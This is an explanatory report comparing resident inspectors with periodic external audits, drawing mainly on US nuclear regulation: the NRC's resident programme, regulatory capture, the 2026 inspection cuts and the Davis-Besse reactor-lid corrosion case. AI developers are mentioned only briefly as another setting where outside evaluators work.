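# Resident inspectors and periodic external audits: evidence from nuclear plants, weapons sites, banks, factories and AI developers

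## Two ways for outsiders to watch a dangerous operation

Governments, and sometimes companies, appoint outsiders to check that dangerous work is done safely. Two arrangements are common. In resident inspection, an outside overseer employs inspectors who have an office at the site they watch and work there on ordinary working days, usually for years. In a periodic external audit, outsiders come for a set time, examine part of the operation, write a report and leave, and they or others return after an interval or an accident. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s, and several sites where the United States makes and handles material for nuclear weapons also have them. Some bank examiners work at desks inside the banks. Factories mostly get audits. In 2026 outside evaluators worked inside AI companies for limited periods, an arrangement with features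 of both. This report calls the organisation under inspection, whether plant, bank or AI developer, the host.

Suppose a nuclear plant has a backup pump that should send cooling water to the reactor if the main pumps fail. On 3 March a technician shuts a valve in the pump's pipe for a repair and forgets to reopen it. On 13 March a colleague notices and opens it. The main pumps kept running, so no harm came of it, but the plant had no backup for ten days and nobody knew. Outside auditors visited the previous October and will return the next October, when the valve will be open. If the colleague did not write the episode down, they will find no sign of it.

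A resident inspector has ten days to catch the problem with the valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says its inspectors spend their days on tasks such as reading the operators' logbook in the control room, looking over areas of the plant and watching repairs to important systems. The inspector might find the problem during any of these tasks, but could also miss it, since a plant has thousands of valves and the inspector may be in another building that week.

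The auditors have an advantage too. Suppose the colleague did write it down. A team that spends a fortnight with a year of maintenance records may notice that this was the fourth valve left in the wrong position, each time after a repair by the same contractor. The resident, who dealt with the four cases months apart, may never have connected them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for nuclear regulators, recommends team inspections for much the same reason. In its guidance, the IAEA asks these teams to look for underlying causes and to work out whether a fault is isolated or part of something broader. An overseer's formal record of either kind of deficiency is called a finding.

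The IAEA distinguishes planned inspections, which follow a programme, from reactive ones, which follow an event, and either kind may be announced or unannounced. Announcing a visit helps ensure that the documents are ready and the right people are at work. An inspector who comes unannounced sees the plant as it normally runs, at any hour. An unannounced visit on 8 March might have caught the valve, and would have had a better chance than an announced one, because staff who expect inspectors tend to check their own plant first.

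Regulators can usually use both methods. The IAEA advises them to base the frequency of inspections on a site's risk, complexity and record, and lists resident inspectors among the factors that may change how often other inspections happen.

### The NRC and the DNFSB

The two best-known users of resident inspectors in the nuclear field are American agencies. The NRC licenses civilian nuclear power plants, writes their safety rules, checks that they follow the rules and can punish companies that break them. The NRC's *Resident Inspector* defines a resident inspector as one who inspects a single plant full-time. The agency puts at least two at each site. In December 2022 it had about 150 of them, including a few at fuel factories and construction sites. That number may have changed, because the NRC has since reorganised itself and "rebaselined" its reactor oversight, according to a September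 2026 letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) watches the weapons sites, which belong to the Department of Energy. Congress created it in 1988 to give the Secretary of Energy independent advice, because the Secretary both operates and regulates those sites. According to the DNFSB's *Agency Financial Report* (2026), the Board had 14 resident inspectors, who wrote 249 weekly reports in fiscal year 2025. The Board has also long sent people on visits. An archived Department of Energy page, *A General Description*, puts the number at about 200 a year, each lasting two or three days.

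### Four things that "resident" runs together

An NRC resident inspector has a desk inside the plant, which is what people usually picture, along with a legal right to information, a frequent supply of it, and time to spend on one plant. At the Clinton plant in Illinois, the residents' office is officially a small patch of federal land, as a reporter found on a tour for IPM Newsroom's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*. An inspector can have any one of these four things with little or none of the others.

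The right to information came before resident inspectors. The NRC's authority to inspect comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to an NRC fact sheet, and for more than two decades the inspectors who used it travelled to plants from five regional offices and did not live near them. *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, found that a regional inspector had spent about a quarter of the time on site and the rest in the office, preparing for inspections and evaluating them. The IAEA's standards call for free access to any facility at any time, subject to safety, and a regulator can hold that right in full even if it visits only once in three years.

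Frequency can do without people on site, or even people who know the host. In American securities markets the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices brokers, runs software over the trade reports that brokers must file. The data arrive constantly, and no analyst needs to know much about any one broker. The nuclear equivalent would be a sensor that reported the valve's position to the regulator, which would beat any resident, since the alert would come within minutes. It would work only if somebody had thought to put a sensor on that valve. Standardised data suit the faults that people have already imagined. (Frequency does need some right behind it, admittedly, but a narrow one will do.)

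Britain has the clearest case of inspectors who follow a site closely without being based there. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) names one inspector for every licensed site, who is the regulator's main contact there, follows up incidents and leads on long-running work such as the ten-yearly safety review. This inspector typically spends about one week in four at the site, according to ONR's *Nuclear site licensing*. Some visit less often. The inspector for Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, lives in Preston in the north of England and travels up every other month, according to ONR's *Our People* (2025). An inspector in the third year of the job knows the site's history and its managers, but misses what a resident might come across by chance, such as an odd log entry or a worker who stops by the office with a worry.

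Inspectors can be stationed at a site and still be denied information, as the IAEA has been at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The Russian military has controlled the plant since March 2022, and the IAEA has kept experts there since that September. In August 2025, after nearly three years of continuous residence, the IAEA team asked to see a new dam on the channel of a cooling pond, which mattered for the reactors' supply of cooling water. It was refused on security grounds, and in the same week it could not get into the western part of a turbine hall, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deny IAEA access to newly built dam* (2025). The DNFSB faced a milder form of the problem in 2026, when its chair told Congress that the Board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases, as Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top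 safety watchdog can't get full access*.

Resident inspection combines a desk on site, wide access and a team that knows the host, and a site may need some of these but not others. The desk matters most where the danger is in physical things that an inspector can see while walking around. Where the work is recorded in documents and databases, an overseer may get most of the benefit from wide access and a team that knows the host, even if that team works elsewhere.

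### What an overseer can do with what it learns

If an inspector does find the valve shut, the next step depends on the powers of the inspector's employer. The mildest power is to give advice. The inspector tells the shift supervisor, who has someone open the valve. This resolves many problems. The DNFSB's residents frequently settle matters through informal feedback to site staff, according to the DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors*.

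An overseer may also publish its findings. The DNFSB puts its residents' weekly reports on its website. It can also send written recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. It cannot enforce them, but the Secretary must answer publicly and in writing, as the trade newspaper Exchange Monitor notes. The effect of publication depends on how much interest it draws from other people, such as members of Congress, journalists and neighbours of the site.

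Fines and stoppages put direct pressure on the host. The NRC can fine a plant's owner. A regulator that grants licences can usually also suspend or revoke them, and under IAEA guidance, granting a licence should never rule this out. A regulator with that power can keep a reactor shut down until the owner explains why its valves repeatedly end up in the wrong position.

Individual inspectors rarely hold the heavier powers. An NRC resident who finds something significant tells the plant's operators and NRC managers, and the agency then considers enforcement. Escalation means passing a concern the host has not fixed to someone with power to act, so it works only if there is such a person. In August 2025 only two of the DNFSB's five seats were filled, one by a member close to the end of a term. The US Government Accountability Office warned in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025)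 that a Board of one would have limited authority. Residents could still find shut valves under such a Board, but it could do less about their findings.

The legal scholar Peter Wills thinks it matters whether an overseer can act on what it finds, even if the host would hear about the problem anyway. His paper *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as robust powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. The two support each other. A company has a reason to be open with a supervisor who can delay its product, because openness can earn lighter treatment. An overseer without that discretion has little to offer for candour and little to threaten for silence, so it depends on the host's goodwill for information. The IAEA's team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is the extreme case. When a drone strike damaged the outside of a turbine building,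 the team could inspect the damage and describe it publicly, and the agency's director general could call for such attacks to stop (World Nuclear News, *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'*), but the team had no power over whoever launched the drone. Its presence is still valuable in a war where each side disputes the other's account, and in the IAEA's *Update 310* (2025) the director general called it essential to reducing the risk of an accident.

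However, staff may talk more freely to an adviser than to someone who can fine their employer, which may partly explain the informal fixes at the weapons sites. This advantage exists only where the host would rather fix a problem than hide it, and people worry least about those hosts.

### Capture

An overseer may have full rights and powers and still go easy on the host. Scholars of regulation call this capture. The law professor James Kwak's 2014 chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* starts from a strict definition, in which regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A looser definition is more useful for inspectors: an overseer's drift towards the host's interests or outlook, whether or not the host planned it.

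Material capture works through money and careers. Bribery is the crude form, but the usual forms are legal. An agency may depend for its budget on fees from the firms it oversees, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and an inspector may hope for a better-paid job with the host. For example, a resident inspector who wants to work at the plant one day might report a valve problem as minor. In finance, Kwak reports that 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

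Cultural capture doesn't require such a motive. Kwak argues that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. A resident who has spent four years among the same technicians may know that the shift supervisor is careful and honestly conclude that the valve error was a slip. That conclusion may even be right, which makes this kind of capture hard to spot.

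Kwak's evidence for the mechanisms of cultural capture comes largely from experiments. People whom researchers sort into arbitrary groups give more money to their own group and punish its members less. Players who received a "star" for their score on a trivia quiz, in effect at random, got better offers in a bargaining game. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others. The stakes in these experiments were small and the acquaintances short compared with those in an inspector's career. Kwak also concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

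Kwak recounts an anecdote from inside a bank. In 2010 a team from the new US consumer finance regulator visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office greeted someone who seemed to be one of the visitors, and the person replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff on site. One remark proves nothing about the quality of that employee's work, but it shows that the employee identified with the bank rather than with the visiting regulators.

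Any overseer can be subject to material capture. An auditor whose firm wants next year's contract from the same host has as strong a motive to go easy on it as any resident does. Cultural capture comes from contact, so it should be stronger when an inspector concentrates on one host and has a desk there, the same features that give a resident ten days to find the valve. Wills adds that the risk is most acute where the host can pay far more than the government does.

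The usual defence is rotation, which requires inspectors to move to another host after a fixed number of years. The NRC allows up to seven years at one plant, and ONR's site inspectors typically serve up to five. With each move, the overseer loses some of what the inspector had learned about the place, and a newcomer may need a year or more to learn which valves to check.

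## How the NRC's resident inspectors work

Until 1978 the NRC inspected power plants by sending staff from its five regional offices. An operating reactor typically had two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days. One principal inspector kept track of each site, and specialists in fields such as welding or radiation protection inspected their own subjects. Inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time on site, so they took much of their evidence from written records. Ernst Volgenau, the agency's head of inspection, conceded in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977) that the approach had to place "considerable confidence in records".

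This also suited the NRC's view that a plant's owner is responsible for safety and the agency's job is to check that the owner has sound controls and follows them. Volgenau kept that principle. The problem was that inspectors had little chance to check a record against what it described.

### From two inspectors to two at every site

In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial in which two inspectors were stationed near reactors, each covering two sites. Over two years the agency got more inspection time on site and a better picture of the plants' problems, according to Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*. It saw no clear evidence that either inspector had lost objectivity, though a trial with two people could hardly have settled that.

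In April 1977 Volgenau's office compared five ways of organising inspection and projected each one to fiscal year 1981.

| Arrangement | Staff | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only | 925 | 43.1 | 175 |
| Inspectors living near a cluster of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220 |
| Full-time residents at every site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375 |
| As above, but round the clock at operating reactors | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825 |
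| Full-time residents, plus an inspector always in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320 |

Volgenau recommended full-time residents, who would add 200,000 hours on site compared with the regional system for $12.3 million, or about $60 an hour. Round-the-clock presence would have added another 450,000 hours for $11.5 million, or about $25 an hour. Volgenau rejected this because little of significance happens at a plant on the night shift, and a highly qualified inspector would find the job dull. Full-time residents would already do eight times as much direct observation and measurement as regional inspectors did, and staying all night would add only modestly to that.

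The study used "very subjective criteria" to value an hour of an inspector's presence, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). Volgenau also said the main drawback of the recommended option was that full-time residents ran the greatest risk of losing their objectivity.

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts that the commissioners approved the plan in June 1977 and that the NRC posted its first 20 residents in fiscal year 1978. The agency aimed to have at least one inspector at each site by 1981. In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and that July the commissioners raised the minimum to two residents at most sites. The additional residents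 were to spend nearly all their time watching plant staff work.

The NRC planned to have 49 resident inspectors in place by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, partly because the accident had drawn people away. Two months later it had 57 and had picked 60 more to move. Its target was 157 by the end of September 1980. Most of the recruits came from the regional offices, and Greher and colleagues reported concern that the regions would be short of experienced people for a while.

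### The doubts of 1979

Congress had worried about capture from the start. A House committee called some loss of objectivity a "natural outgrowth" of daily contact with the plant's staff. In GAO's account, a resident gets to know most employees by first name and comes to feel part of the organisation. When outsiders question the plant, the resident may take this as criticism of his or her own judgement and begin to defend it. This differs a little from the group loyalty that Kwak described, because an inspector who has passed a plant's maintenance for two years has a personal stake in having been right.

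The NRC told Congress that it would choose mature and experienced people, limit each posting to three years, tighten the code of conduct and keep residents in frequent contact with regional supervisors. It had the most confidence in the second resident, because a colleague is well placed to notice when someone starts making excuses for the plant.

Neither the NRC nor GAO knew how to check whether these arrangements worked. A short list of violations can come from a well-run plant or a captured inspector. One resident had reported 14 violations in twelve months and another had reported two. One NRC official speculated that residents with low numbers might have lost their objectivity, and another thought residents might be leaving violations for the regional inspectors to record. The new head of inspection was unsure whether the numbers were low, or what it would mean if they were, and GAO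 could not tell either.

GAO agreed with the NRC in opposing 24-hour coverage, which would have required five or six inspectors per plant. Resident inspectors worked the main day shift, when most maintenance and testing took place, and lived minutes away. GAO added that the studies of the Three Mile Island accident might change its conclusion.

GAO was more critical of how residents spent their time. The NRC had created the job so that someone would watch the work, but it filled the week with routine checks that consisted largely of reading records. One resident complained that the procedures had a "cookbook nature" and feared missing significant problems for lack of time to explore. Residents also spent 20 to 25 per cent of their time on clerical work. Some spent six to eight hours a week driving to a distant post office because the NRC feared that a utility might tamper with mail sent to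 the plant. GAO recommended more observation and more administrative help, and the NRC agreed in principle about observation. By early 1980 the NRC reported that residents spent at least half their time on inspection, about double the share for regional staff.

GAO thought resident inspectors had made surprise visits less important. Managers could usually predict when a regional inspector would come, and getting through the gate could take half an hour, long enough for word to spread. A resident could walk into the control room unescorted on any day. GAO still saw value in unannounced security inspections.

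GAO also asked what a resident inspector should do on seeing a safety valve open that should be closed, and NRC officials disagreed. Some wanted the inspector only to observe and serve as a link to headquarters, while others thought an inspector who saw trouble coming had a duty to warn the owner. The NRC has since decided that inspectors should speak up.

Training was the weakest point. A resident got seven days on a reactor simulator, while a licensed operator normally got two to three months. The simulator copied a Westinghouse design, even for inspectors assigned to plants by other makers. GAO wanted training comparable to an operator's. The NRC replied that no one person could master every subject, so residents would be generalists supported by specialists from the regions. Training has expanded since then. Candidates now face a qualification board of at least three members, and residents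 take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years, according to the NRC.

### What a resident does now

A site typically has a senior resident inspector and at least one other. Besides reading logbooks and walking the plant, they ask employees whether they have safety concerns, receive formal allegations, and give the agency its first assessment of any incident. They work some nights and weekends. Their assessments appear in public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. But NRC policy lets a site go up to ten consecutive working days without coverage, so the valve in the opening example could have been shut and reopened during such a gap.

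Much of the work follows a fixed list of procedures called the baseline inspection programme, which every plant gets however well it performs. The programme is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since April 2000. Each procedure covers one subject and sets how many samples the inspector must examine. Under "equipment alignment", a resident walks along a safety system and checks that its valves and switches are in the right positions. This is how a resident would be most likely to find our shut valve. Other procedures cover fire protection, severe weather, refuelling and the plant's own decisions that damaged equipment is still fit for use. NRC staff choose the subjects partly by risk. Fire gets a lot of attention because the plants' own risk studies show that it contributes heavily to the chance of core damage.

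If the resident finds the valve shut, the plant has made an error, and the inspector must decide how serious it is. The least serious errors are called "minor". The plant must still fix them, but they do not normally appear as findings in the public report. For anything more serious, the inspector works through a set of screening questions. Some problems are rated Green (very low safety significance) at this stage. Others go to a detailed risk evaluation, which estimates how much the fault raised the risk and can lead to a rating of Green, White (low to moderate significance), Yellow or Red. The NRC generally enters findings rated White or worse in its Action Matrix, a table that sets how much extra attention it gives the plant.

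The line between minor and Green findings has caused most of the arguments, because it depended on judgement. The NRC's regions differed widely in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. After the agency issued guidance and trained inspectors in 2015, the number of Green findings that inspectors identified fell steeply, while the number revealed by effects on equipment or operations fell much less. A change in the number of Green findings may therefore reflect a change in how inspectors judge problems as much as a change in the plants.

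In 2026 the NRC raised the threshold for treating a problem as more than minor. King, its top staff official, proposed in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a problem should count only if it had some "actual impact", and the commissioners agreed. The shut valve in our example would still count because it disabled the backup pump for ten days. If the valve had been half open and the pump could still have delivered enough water, the error would now be minor.

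The new rule should be easier to apply consistently. It also removes from the public record many small errors that could together reveal a pattern, such as one contractor repeatedly leaving valves in the wrong position. The plant's own files should still contain these errors, so an inspector inside can spot the pattern, but a journalist or a citizens' group probably cannot. At least one NRC staff member formally objected to the change, and the agency has withheld both the objection and its reply from the public.

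### The specialists who visit

Residents report to supervisors in a regional office, which also sends specialist inspectors to the plants. The specialists' largest job has been inspecting engineering. Design flaws can go unnoticed for decades in calculations that nobody sees on a walk through the plant. Under a four-year cycle that began in January 2023, each site was due one comprehensive engineering inspection of about 490 hours and three narrower ones of about 210 hours each. Other visiting inspectors check emergency plans, radiation protection and operator training, and stage mock attacks to test the plant's guards.

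A team also visited every two years to check whether the plant was finding and fixing its own problems. King's staff compared the team's results with those of the rest of the programme. Over ten years, the procedure on this subject produced 972 findings, more than any other, and 12 of them were White. Residents and regional inspectors found all 12 during ordinary inspections or while following up selected problems, and none came from the team inspections.

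This is some of the better evidence that continuous inspection finds problems that a scheduled team does not. It isn't decisive, because the teams came rarely and there were only twelve cases in a decade. A team may also prompt a plant to fix weaknesses before they become White findings, which a count of findings would not show.

### Rules against capture

Residents usually live near the plants they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. In 1979, according to GAO, inspectors also had to be careful about which clubs their wives joined and who their children's best friends were, in towns where plant employees might be the only people with a similar background. GAO thought such strict rules were necessary but expected them to make inspectors harder to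 recruit and keep.

Supervisors are supposed to watch for any loss of objectivity, and the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* makes managers responsible for overseeing inspectors' work on site. The agency also tracks whether residents gain varied experience, to help protect their objectivity. That measure was red for 2025, which *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes to that year's government shutdown. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported an investigation into inconsistent guidance on residents' tours and objectivity.

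The NRC has several times changed how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. The limit was three years at first. The NRC raised it to five in 1981, when mortgage rates were high and inspectors were losing money on every move. In 1983 GAO recommended that the agency stop forcing inspectors to move by a fixed date. A resident took one to two years to learn a plant, so a three-year tour left only a year or two of full proficiency. The commissioners dropped the limit in January 1984. Four years later, managers restored the five-year limit to keep inspectors objective and bring a fresh look to each plant.

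Callan's 1997 staff paper weighed objectivity against experience when the agency was considering extending the limit on a resident's time at one site from five years to seven. Callan defined objectivity as basing conclusions on observable facts, and thought the five-year limit had helped preserve it, but the paper's figures cover only experience and turnover. In November 1997, junior residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1. In the latest fiscal year, 39 of roughly 170 people had left the programme, twice as many as three years earlier. Most residents were evidently moving on well before either limit would apply.

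The immediate reason for trying seven-year tours was to save moving costs. Suspending the five-year rule for two years would save $1.75 million, and the staff planned to phase in the longer tours from fiscal year 1998.

In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit on a resident inspector's tour from seven years to ten because the NRC was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that making people move every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them. The commissioners also approved up to three years of full-time remote work at the end of a tour for inspectors who would otherwise have to relocate. They asked staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention, but not on objectivity. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to residents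 at nuclear fuel plants and added guidance on staying objective.

Longer tours may not solve the staffing problem. When the NRC compared its programme with others, it found that the Department of Energy sets no limit on the tours of its facility representatives, who do similar work at the department's own sites. Most stay for their whole careers, and the department reported no concerns about their objectivity, but it too had trouble filling the jobs after a run of retirements. The comparison is loose because the representatives work for the sites' owner, so it matters less if they come to share the owner's outlook than if an NRC inspector does.

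### The cuts of 2026

NRC staff recommended shorter and less frequent inspections in 2019, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections*. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 asked the agency to inspect more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In July 2025 inspectors began aiming for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average. King proposed the larger changes in February 2026, and the commissioners approved them, with amendments, on 25 March.

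King's figures for baseline inspection, in hours per site per year, were these.

| Subject | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, performance indicators, event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38 per cent. The commissioners then cut engineering inspections more than King had proposed. King had wanted to replace the old cycle, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection every year. At the urging of the chairman, Ho Nieh, the commissioners made it once every three years, or about 58 hours a year. King had also wanted to abolish the routine team inspection of how plants fix their own problems. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners kept it, but with two team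 members instead of four and a visit every three years.

Most of the cut in inspection hours falls on the specialists, who travel to the plants. The residents' own baseline work shrinks by a net 232 hours a year, and King assumed at least two residents at every existing site. Residents are to fill the freed time by helping with the specialists' inspections, for perhaps 100 to 140 hours a year, and by filling in wherever the agency is short of staff. Some of this work may be at other plants. The NRC charges owners for inspection hours at their plants, including hours worked by residents from other sites, so owners have a direct financial interest in fewer hours at their own site.

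GAO had warned against much the same thing in 1979, when it called regional inspection vital and said the NRC should not deplete it as the resident programme grew. King's paper acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, "some latent issues may be missed", and the agency may be slower to spot the early causes of declining safety. The commissioners ordered training to prepare residents for the new subjects. Training can help with an emergency drill, but I expect it to help much less with design calculations, which take years of specialised practice.

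The argument for the cuts is that the plants' safety record has improved. Since 2000 the yearly number of accident precursors (events that moved a plant measurably closer to core damage) has fallen by about 60 per cent, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. Shutdowns are good evidence because they happen whether or not an inspector is looking. Findings above Green have fallen by about 70 per cent, but they are weaker evidence because inspectors produce them and the NRC changed some of the thresholds. King's staff credited better equipment and maintenance for the improvement, and conceded that they could not calculate how many inspection hours a given safety record calls for. The plants also achieved this record under the larger inspection programme, so it is not evidence of how they will perform under the smaller one.

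The NRC's staff aim to finish an assessment of the revised programme by December 2028. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee published a letter to Nieh that questioned whether the agency had adequately weighed the combined effect of its reforms on independent oversight, and requested records including the staff's written objections. According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the commissioners have handed most future revisions of the oversight process to the staff, who can announce them in internal notes that the agency does not always publish. Outsiders may therefore find later changes harder to follow. The guarantee of two residents covers only existing large reactors, and the staff are still deciding whether to post any residents at the next generation of designs.

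## Davis-Besse and the pandemic: two tests of NRC residents

In the late 1990s, acid was eating a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant had resident inspectors, regular visits from regional specialists and a good reputation at the NRC, but no inspector noticed the hole. Workers found it in March 2002 while repairing something else. The second test came in the spring of 2020, when the NRC told its residents to work mostly from home because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

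### How acid got through the lid

Water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel at Davis-Besse. Operators dissolve boric acid in it because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. The reactor vessel's lid is carbon steel about 6.6 inches (17 cm) thick, with a thin inner lining of stainless steel. About 69 nozzles for the control rods pass through the lid. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists rust but can crack slowly in hot water under stress.

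When a crack goes through a nozzle, a little water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry acid crystals do steel little harm, but a wet, concentrated solution can corrode up to four inches of steel a year. Red or brown deposits are a sign of corrosion, because rust stains the white crystals. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later calculated that the worst crack had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources and no leak at all through the vessel itself, but a figure for total leakage does not show where the water is coming from.

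The lid was also hard to see because it was inside the containment building, beneath insulation, and staff could look at it only through small holes in the surrounding structure. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have improved the view, mainly because of its cost, according to a 2004 GAO report.

On 5 March 2002 a nozzle under repair tipped sideways, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Around it, workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches in the reactor's lid that went all the way down to the lining. The lining had been holding the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. In 2004 the agency estimated that the lid might have lasted another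 2 to 13 months, though it was very uncertain how fast the cracks and the corrosion would have grown.

### What people saw, and when

In the summer of 2002, a task force investigated why nobody had stopped the damage, and concluded in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* that it had been preventable.

At the 1996 and 1998 refuelling shutdowns, the plant's staff found boric acid on the lid and filed a report each time. They blamed flanges above the lid, which had leaked for years. In 1998 a visiting NRC specialist watched the examination of a weld on one of the control rod housings, and later did not recall seeing any acid.

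**Late 1998 to May 1999.** Acid particles in the building's air began to coat the air coolers, which staff had seldom needed to clean before. They now cleaned them 17 times in about six months. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day. At first there was a good explanation, because a change to a relief valve's piping was letting steam into the building and unidentified leakage had reached 0.8 gallons a minute.

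**May to September 1999.** After the plant restored the piping, leakage fell to about 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, still above the 0.06 or less of earlier years. The filters kept clogging, now with a reddish-brown material. A laboratory identified it as fine iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, which meant steel was corroding somewhere in the building. Staff checked the flanges during this shutdown and found no leaks, but many at the plant continued to blame the flanges.

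The residents knew about the leak, the coolers and the rust. They discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports between February and September 1999. In the last one, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the plant would search the building thoroughly at the next refuelling. The plant appears to have done only its routine checks, and no NRC inspector followed up.

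The residents also told their supervisor, a branch chief in the regional office. The chief noted the symptoms in a daily log many times over about three years, and said that most such matters went to a daily staff meeting, which headquarters joined by telephone. Most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about the symptoms. When the region condensed the five inspection reports for its yearly review of the plant, it kept two entries, both praising the plant's efforts. The review did not mention the leak.

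In August 1999, the NRC penalised FirstEnergy because boric acid had corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse. The company promised better procedures and training. The NRC never went back to check the results, and some of the engineers who later dealt with the reactor lid had not taken the training.

In April 2000, the plant shut down to refuel, and its staff wrote a report on the reactor lid, number 2000-0782, that described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits and included photographs. According to GAO, a FirstEnergy official said he had shown the report to one of the two residents. That resident did not remember it but had no reason to doubt the official, and said the photographs would not have seemed significant at the time. The second resident had quite possibly read the report, but would have assumed that the plant would clean the lid before restarting. The senior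 resident told the task force that he had known of acid on the lid, remembered it as white, and had neither looked into it nor told his supervisor.

That month, a visiting NRC specialist watched tests on a weld of the lid during the week the plant filmed the deposits. The specialist also reviewed a related report about acid that hid the lid's bolts, and accepted the plant's response. The plant then washed the lid and announced a successful cleaning in its newsletter, but a good deal of acid remained. Its quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" based on the paperwork, without looking at the lid, the work or the video.

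In February 2001, an NRC team checked how well the plant was fixing its problems, about two and a half years after the previous such inspection. The team picked its cases from a list of one-line summaries. The summary of report 2000-0782 mentioned acid leaking from holes near the lid, but not its colour or quantity, and the team did not select it. Nobody at the regional office had suggested looking at the leak. Outside reviewers had also noted the plant's long history of leaks but had not connected the symptoms.

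Inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to examine their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its spring refuelling. That autumn, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then accepted a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. In its presentations, FirstEnergy disclosed that some acid remained on the lid, but it used still images of the cleaner nozzles and did not show the amount of acid or its colour.

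The residents' silence in April 2000 affected the NRC's decision to let the plant keep running. The NRC's Inspector General conducted a second inquiry, into that refuelling. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists its findings, including that the inspectors at the plant did not pass on the contents of report 2000-0782, so headquarters did not have them when it made the decision. GAO noted that the agency thought it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and could get such proof only by shutting the plant down. The photographs would not quite have been proof, but they were the best evidence available without stopping the reactor.

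### Why the residents did not act

The task force listed three facts that someone would have had to connect: the leak had continued for years with no known source, steel was corroding somewhere, and acid had turned up on the lid at three refuellings in a row and been poorly explained. It judged that the residents knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000. Being on site gave them the information, as supporters of resident inspection would expect, but didn't help them see what it meant.

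One reason is that they did not know what to look for. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or the cracking of these nozzles. The NRC had recognised both dangers years earlier, and in 1993 had agreed with the industry that routine checks would find a leak before it did serious damage. Its procedure for inspecting plants' acid-control programmes was optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001. France, by contrast, required plants to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling.

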